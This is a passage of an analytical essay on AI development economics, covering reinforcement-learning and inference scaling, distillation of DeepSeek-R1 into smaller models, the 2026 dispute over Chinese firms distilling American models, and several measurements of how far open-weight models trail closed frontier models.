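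It is less certain whether reinforcement learning follows scaling laws like those for pre-training. Its gains depend partly on earlier spending on pre-training, because a model that never succeeds at a task has no successful attempts to learn from. Millidge similarly argues that reinforcement learning began to work once ordinary training had made models good enough to earn some reward. Small models also tend to stop improving at a lower level than large ones, according to Forethought, which calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Better methods matter too, and Epoch AI cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which improved algorithms made performance rise more steeply with compute.

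A modest amount of reinforcement learning is within a smaller firm's means. Suppose a firm takes an open-weight model with 49 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has, and lets it make a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Writing the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes about six more:

8 × 49 billion × 10 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

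At the rental prices used earlier, that is around $10,000, or several times as much if the processors are idle much of the time, as they often are in this kind of training. Building the tasks and a reliable way to score them will usually cost more than the compute. A smaller firm can do this for one or two kinds of work, while a leading developer can do it for thousands at once.

Inference compute behaves more like classical scaling. Reasoning models' scores tend to rise by equal amounts each time the number of reasoning tokens is multiplied by the same factor, so each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last. When a model writes 20,000 tokens before answering instead of 500, it uses 40 times the compute. But the customer pays for this compute one answer at a time. A developer has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run before earning anything from it,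 whereas a firm with five staff can buy 40 times the reasoning for only its ten hardest cases, whether it rents a model or adapts one.

Reinforcement learning, data and inference are each partly a form of scaling, in that results improve with spending and each further gain costs more. They do not all favour the richest developer as pre-training does. Inference compute favours it least, and general-purpose reinforcement learning probably favours it most, because such training needs both a strong base model and a large number of tasks.

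The secret-sauce study includes no models newer than March 2025, so it misses most of the period in which spending on reinforcement learning and inference grew. In his review for Epoch AI, written in early 2026, Anson Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was a more likely reason than improvements that depend on scale. His observation counts against the idea that pre-training compute still explains 80 to 90 percent of progress at the frontier. It is weaker evidence about compute in general, because spending on reinforcement learning and inference was rising at the same time.

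### Experiments and figures that would settle more of it

The most useful experiment would repeat the work of Gundlach and colleagues and of Patel and Han at a scale that matters to companies. A simple version would train four models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, one for each pairing of 2020 or 2026 methods with 2020 or 2026 data, and repeat the set at 10²² and 10²³. At about $2.6 million for each of the largest runs, the compute would cost roughly $12 million, less than the $20 million that Arcee spent on its four models. A smaller developer could count on the same benefit as the leaders if the newer methods reduced the compute needed 10-fold at every scale, but could expect to fall further behind with each new idea if the reduction was 3-fold at 10²² and 30-fold at 10²⁴.

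To measure how much compute contributes to reinforcement learning, researchers would need to train base models of several sizes from the same family, each with different amounts of compute on the same tasks, and test them on work unlike anything in the training. All the models would have to answer with the same number of reasoning tokens, or the results would mix the effects of training compute and inference compute. Forethought points out that there is no agreed way to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, which is probably where most of the value of reinforcement learning lies.

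Outsiders could also learn a lot from existing models if developers published how much compute they used for each model's pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, including any compute that went into a teacher model. The spending totals that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed do not show how much went into any one model.

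## Whether developers with less compute can keep up

Followers can reach an existing level of ability with far less compute than the leaders needed, but the leaders also have far more compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could use it efficiently enough to stay close. It might invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Copying and training on outputs mainly help it catch up, so it would have to invent something to overtake them. Whatever it does must also help it more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

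### Inventing and copying

A shortage of compute can push researchers to find savings. One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, GRPO, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The standard method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. As DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), GRPO does without this second model. The model being trained writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the software compares each answer's reward with those of the whole group:

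advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely.

DeepSeek published GRPO, though, so richer developers can use it too. Ho thinks richer developers probably also invent faster, because they can run more experiments and some ideas prove useful only at large scale. They also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a two-to-one difference even after allowing for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Ho accepts that these inventions may not have required much compute, which was Sutskever's argument for small research companies.

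Copying can be quick once people know that something is possible. Seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a program that scored 80 on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold's 90. The team had little public information to work from and may have used half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months.

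Ho still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. A follower that learned a leader's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their work. Copying may favor followers more than Ho suggests, because they have more to learn. But leaders publish less, which limits what followers can learn from them.

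### How distillation works

In distillation as researchers first defined it, the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. For each token, training reduces

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

where the sum covers every token that could come next. If the teacher gives "river" 60 percent and "stream" 30 percent, the student learns that both are reasonable. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the word the teacher chose. The student then trains on the teacher's answers as on any other text, which people in the industry now also call distillation.

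DeepSeek used text in this way to pass on the abilities of R1, its first reasoning model. It took questions with checkable answers, had a version of the model answer each several times, and kept only correct answers with readable reasoning. This gave about 600,000 examples, and another 200,000 covered writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. The roughly 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

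By the usual rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over this data takes 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $2,000 at the rental prices used earlier. Buying as many tokens from a closed model would cost $43,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Distillation is cheap because other people have already paid to develop the teacher and pre-train the student. Developers of most closed reasoning models hide or summarise the reasoning, whereas R1's was shown in full, so an outsider usually has poorer material to work with than DeepSeek had.

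### How much the students kept

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the distilled models' scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school pupils; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
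| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student did nearly as well as R1 with a twentieth of the total parameters, but it needs about as much compute per token because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each one. The smallest student scored 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH but only 36 percent as high on AIME. Its GPQA score makes it look better than it is, because guessing among the four options would earn 25 percent. The student beat that by 9 points, and R1 by 46.

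Small distilled models lose breadth partly because facts take up parameters, while a method for solving equations applies to many problems. Breadth also depends on the training examples, and three quarters of DeepSeek's were mathematics or code. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts. Casual users may not notice the difference, since human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

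The 7-billion-parameter student evidently learned something about solving problems, rather than just memorizing AIME answers from its training data. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested it on the 2024 exam and on the 2025 exam, which took place after DeepSeek released R1. The student outscored the Qwen model it started from by 32 percentage points on the 2024 exam (52.3 percent versus 20.7) and by 30 on the 2025 exam (39.0 versus 8.7).

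Distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning alone. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 47 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version. Further reinforcement learning can improve a student beyond what it learned from its teacher, but this requires the kind of training that distillation was meant to avoid. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter student whose score rose from 55.5 to 69.8 percent after such training, level with the student twice its size.

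A small set of examples is enough only for some purposes. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's student models with Qwen models trained on s1K, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples. At 32 billion parameters, both scored about 60 percent on GPQA, but on AIME the s1K model scored 37 percent and DeepSeek's scored 83. (Each AIME question counts for about three percentage points, so the AIME scores are rough.) At 1.5 billion parameters, the s1K model was far behind even on MATH, with 43 percent to DeepSeek's 82.

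### How much compute distillation saves

From these students, Ho estimates that distillation can reduce the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by hundreds of times or more on MATH. The difference suggests that savings on a single test are a poor guide to savings for general ability. Ho therefore also considers Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. By his account, it beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means a sixth of the pre-training compute. But Olmo 3 also benefited from other improvements, so Ho treats a sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have contributed.

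He concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and that inventing and copying do little to close the rest. Compute therefore remains the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier. He calls his evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this.

Ho judges each way of catching up largely by itself, but their savings multiply. If distillation saves a factor of four, copying and cheaper research need to supply only another factor of 2.5 to close a tenfold gap. On the other hand, tenfold understates the gap. Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025. Z.ai spent about a nineteenth of that on research compute in a year, and MiniMax about a twenty-ninth, though the periods differ. It is also unclear how much computation a dollar buys in each country.

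A developer that can't close the compute gap may still reach the leader's current level, only later. Suppose it still has 2.5 times less effective compute than the leader after distillation. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, it would reach that level in about five months without any increase in compute. At the ends of his range, it would take about three months if methods improve 50-fold a year, or sixteen if they improve twofold. It would get there sooner if its compute also grew. These are rough calculations, not measured lags, but they show why a developer with much less compute might stay a steady distance behind the leader instead of ceasing to compete.

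### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates it as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 processors, which Nvidia made less capable for export to China. The full training took 2.788 million processor-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. Pre-training accounted for all but about $250,000 of this.

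In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1 first appeared, DeepSeek released R1, built on V3's base model. Reinforcement learning alone had raised that model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and R1 came close to o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. Many people took the $5.6 million as the cost of matching OpenAI, and technology shares fell.

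The figure is believable for what it covers. To do V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training in the reported time, the processors had to average about 35 percent of the peak speed assumed earlier. That is at the top of the usual range, but DeepSeek used less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to reach a similar figure, 2.5 million hours, and concluded that the scaling laws still applied to DeepSeek.

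But the figure leaves out a lot, as DeepSeek's report acknowledged. It excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, some of which went into V3's predecessor, V2. It prices processors by the hour, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid to buy or operate them. It also excludes salaries and the development of the early R1 models whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. If DeepSeek divided its compute between research and final runs in the same proportions as Z.ai and MiniMax, a $5.6 million run implies $25 million to $45 million of research compute in all.

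In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, raised another objection. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models. Buying such data would add little to the total, since even 10 billion tokens would cost only $100,000 at $10 per million. The objection matters only if DeepSeek's figure should also include part of the billions of dollars spent developing the American models.

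The advisory's list of teacher models doesn't fit the original DeepSeek models well either. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after R1 and so could only have helped train later versions. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, but DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training. Outsiders can't check the advisory's account or DeepSeek's without the training data.

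Later followers have spent much more. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on research compute in about a year. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is so large that its parameters alone need a whole server of Nvidia's B300 processors. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand of the start-up Prime Intellect, Lambert imagined a next-generation model that costs Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot $4 billion. He meant these figures as an illustration, but if he is even roughly right about the scale, catching up now costs far more than $5.6 million.

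### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). An advisory in September named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

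Chinese officials have both denied the charge and defended the practice. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

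Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised access to data. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have one in limiting competition.

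A firm that relies on open-weight models most needs to know how much of their quality depends on distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The article also draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much worse the models would be without it.

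The number of exchanges doesn't settle this either. If each of MiniMax's 10 million or more exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the company could have collected 100 billion tokens, over 20 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he argues that distillation matters less as training relies more on reinforcement learning. Claude's answers can teach a model how to begin on a kind of task, but the model then has to improve through its own attempts, and a large run needs tens of millions of them. He thinks grading them all with a top American model would be too slow and far too expensive.

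The expense may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. Grading 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would cost $7.5 million, at an assumed $5 per million tokens read. A company that spends over $100 million a year on research compute could afford that. Speed and the risk that the supplier would notice are probably bigger problems.

Lambert's better argument is that if good examples were enough, anyone could match a follower's model such as Kimi K3 by training on its answers, and nobody has. Researchers have also found that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. A leading open set of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model, and replacing it with a much stronger one has not reliably produced better student models. When a model calls itself Claude, that is little evidence that its abilities came from Claude. It may have learned the name from Claude's answers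 in an early stage of post-training or, as Denain and Wu point out in Z.ai's case, from AI-generated text on the web.

Chinese developers have other advantages that may explain part of their progress. They have fewer customers to serve, so they can put more of their compute into research. Lambert and Brand also believe that Chinese developers have gained compute through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and Chinese-made processors. If so, they are less short of compute than they appear, and their progress is weaker evidence of efficiency. A developer could separate these causes by giving one base model the same post-training with and without American outputs, but publishing the result would disclose its own violations.

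### What happens if the leaders restrict access

Leading developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious accounts. The US agencies also advise them to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An honest start-up whose use suddenly grows might also look suspicious and get worse answers without knowing why. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese developers much.

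Withholding a model altogether is more effective, because other developers then can't train on its answers. Brand expects the leaders to keep more of their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Followers would then fall further behind the best models in existence, but not necessarily behind the best ones a smaller firm can rent. They could still develop the same abilities by reinforcement learning, but they would have to pay for more of the discovery themselves.

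American developers already face a version of this restriction. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, pre-trained its own model, Inkling, but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin its post-training. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites this as evidence that American companies are allowed to learn from Chinese open models but not from GPT or Claude. Sequoia proposes that the leading developers sell training rights, perhaps some time after a model's release. Until they do, a smaller firm that wants to distil a general model should choose an open-weight teacher whose licence allows it. If restrictions slow the Chinese developers, open-weight teachers will improve more slowly.

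### Compute-poor developers are not small firms

The followers in these cases are poor only compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. Arcee spent $20 million on its four models, including salaries, and Z.ai spent more than ten times that on research compute in one year. Brand describes Chinese research teams of 200 or 300 people working on a single model. A start-up with five staff, or a publisher with a small technical team, doesn't have comparable resources.

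Published processor-hours show how much less compute a firm needs if it starts from an existing model. The table prices each processor-hour at $2. The Olmo figure comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), and the figures for the last three models come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

| Training job | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, from scratch | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
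| Olmo 3 32B, from scratch | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Apertus 70B, a Swiss public model, from scratch | about 6 million | about $12 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 258,000 | $0.5 million |
| SEA-LION 70B, Meta's Llama trained further on 200 billion tokens | 76,000 | $0.15 million |

A well-funded start-up could pay for any of these runs. But the cost of a final run excludes the experiments needed to find out what works, and *Olmo 3* stresses that its total assumes a finished recipe with no substantial changes along the way. Even a firm that did everything right would still have a general model competing with Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, which it could have downloaded instead. The followers' success therefore gives a typical smaller firm no reason to expect that it could pre-train a competitive general model.

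## How far open-weight models trail the leaders

The usefulness of the followers' downloadable models to a smaller firm depends partly on how far they trail the models it could rent. Measurements of this lag from 2026 range from just over one month to about eight months, because researchers calculate it differently and use different tests.

### From a score to a number of days

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then count the days since that closed model came out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies this method to the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights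 64 days later, on 4 November. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the average lag for a firm that always uses the best one is longer than the lag on release day. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, was 95 days behind when its weights were released in late July. If nothing better had appeared in the 100 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the lag would have grown to about 195 days and averaged nearly five months over that period.

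The lag also depends on how a firm wants to use the model. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. A firm that wanted to adapt the model had to wait for the weights.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. A firm whose clients refuse Chinese models, as many of Arcee's did, is therefore about six months behind by this measure instead of three.

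A lag in days does not show how much better the newest closed model is. Willison notes that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index when Moonshot launched it, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Changes to the index may explain some of the wider gap, but Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

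### Averages and trend lines

Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest score at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, and counted back to the last day when no closed model had scored higher. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points.

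Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers resampled the test results many times. They used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as level with a leading model if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

Gaps between releases make the lag more uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. It beat GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. Kimi K2.6 could therefore be described as either five or eight months behind.

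Mozilla estimated the lag from task lengths instead of test scores, by fitting trends to METR's measurements. It found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. On its trend, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as open-weight models can.

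But in the same analysis, open-weight models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead. Epoch AI's averages show no sign of this, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, so the growth rates are probably less reliable than the estimated lag.

These figures all describe the best open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. A firm that wants to run a model on its own modest machines is further behind. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored 10 points below the top of its index, and the best that runs on a single processor scored 23 points below.

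### Tests that developers did not choose

Training aimed at public benchmarks can make a model look better than it is. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for this effect. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it was about eight months behind and performed much like GPT-5.

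CAISI tested five fields and committed itself to the set of tests in advance. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, in which a model's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both came out in April 2026, but GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the ability scale that CAISI reports and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800. Every 400 points on that scale multiply the odds of success by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

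| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs into other languages; not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

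The upper and lower rows differ partly because scores are capped at 100 percent, which leaves little room for differences on easy tests. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, GPT-5.5's advantage is 2.7-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.4-fold on ARC-AGI-2. The gap is still larger on the private test, but the contrast is less dramatic than it is in percentages.

CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI, but it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the low scores elsewhere. Its later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was more favourable, finding that the model, released in June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI thinks its own four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

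### Differences between kinds of work

Even on general indexes, the measured gap depends heavily on the mix of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. ECI includes harder mathematics, on which Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

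Mozilla's comparison by type of work is more useful to a firm that knows what it needs. Kimi K3 ranked first in developers' votes on web pages built by models, and it nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5 led by 92 points on an expert-graded test of professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. The gap was wider on finding several facts in a million-token text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41. A web design studio might therefore notice no lag, while a law firm with long case files might notice a large one.

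Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail the leaders by about seven months on spatial reasoning, tested with questions about photos of furniture assembly. The lag was six to seven months on cyberattack skills, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026. The Decoder reports a similar estimate of 5.7 months, from a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of cyber tasks.

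Cyberattack tests are relevant even to smaller firms that don't need a model to break into networks, because they also show whether a model can carry out a plan over dozens of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds GLM-5.2 four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations. In 2025, it found lags of 6 to 10 months.

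AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3 did not repeat it. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that asked a model to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so a paying customer might not get that performance. Still, Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders on difficult work with many steps, though it was close to them on general indexes.

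### Whether the lag keeps halving

The research firm SemiAnalysis has published the strongest case that open-weight models are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the record into three periods, because any one test eventually becomes too easy to tell good models apart. They chose tests to suit each period, scaled the scores so that the period's best result was 100, and averaged them. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match an early leading closed model.

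During early scaling, the first period, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models didn't overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in March 2023. In the second period, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, which began with reliable agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves in each period.

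Three data points are very few, and the time halved in the last step only if one starts from Opus 4.5. Starting from GPT-5.2, it fell by less than a third. The first data point depends even more on the starting model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of it seven and a half months later. Starting from GPT-4o, the three times would be 7.5, 8.5, and either 4.8 or 6 months, which show no clear trend.

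Other records don't show steady halving either. Raschka's release-day lags are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two periods. Another halving would bring the catch-up time to between two and three months. Ho thinks a follower needs about that long to train a model even if it knows the leader's methods.

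Cloutier and colleagues also have doubts about their tests. Kimi K3 outscores Fable 5 on their index for the agentic period, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They partly credit the software Anthropic has built around it, but they also say that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on similar tasks. If users still prefer the older closed model, the open-weight model had probably not yet caught up with it at work when it passed it on these tests. The evidence supports the weaker claim that open-weight models now take about half a year to acquire a new kind of ability, down from more than a year.

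### Models that the leaders have not released

Most lags are measured as the time since the leaders reached the level that open-weight models have now. A firm deciding whether to wait for an open-weight model needs to know how long one will take to reach the leaders' present level. Nobody can measure that in advance, so scaling01 extended past trends and forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about 8.6 months after Anthropic gave that model to selected customers.

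Mythos Preview shows how much the measured lag depends on the starting date. scaling01 estimates that it scored 161 on ECI, almost the same as the 160 of Fable 5, which Anthropic later released to everyone. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so an open-weight model had probably reached roughly this level on general tests by 4 November. The table gives the number of days from four starting points to that date.

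| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Days until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview | 24 February | 253 |
| Selected customers could use Mythos Preview | 7 April | 211 |
| Anyone could rent Fable 5 | 9 June | 148 |
| Anyone could rent Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score | 1 September | 64 |

The lags in the first three rows could be too long if another open-weight model reached the same level earlier, or if Anthropic's staff had a less finished version in February. They could be too short for cyberattack skills, on which Kimi K3 was still far behind in July. Even for general ability, the lag is two months by one count and more than eight by another.

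Cloutier and colleagues argue that longer safety testing does not explain the recent narrowing of the lag, because long delays between training and release are not new. They say GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and they estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5.

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, argues that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely, but opposes stopping altogether. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that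 model in research to improve later ones.

A release pause and a training delay affect the lag differently. If Anthropic keeps training but stops releasing, open-weight models will catch up with its public models while its private ones may move further ahead. The measured lag would shrink even if the true lag grew. A training delay could narrow the true lag too, if followers keep working and other leading developers don't take Anthropic's place. Only available models matter to a firm choosing what to use next month, but unreleased models matter most to the question of who controls the most capable AI.

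### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

Even an accurate lag in months does not show how much less the follower's model can do. If the length of task that models can complete grows at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the lag stays at the 5.7 months that Lyptus Research found. The Decoder reports that in the same study, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, and every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. The table adds a four-month doubling time, scaling01's figure for software tasks.

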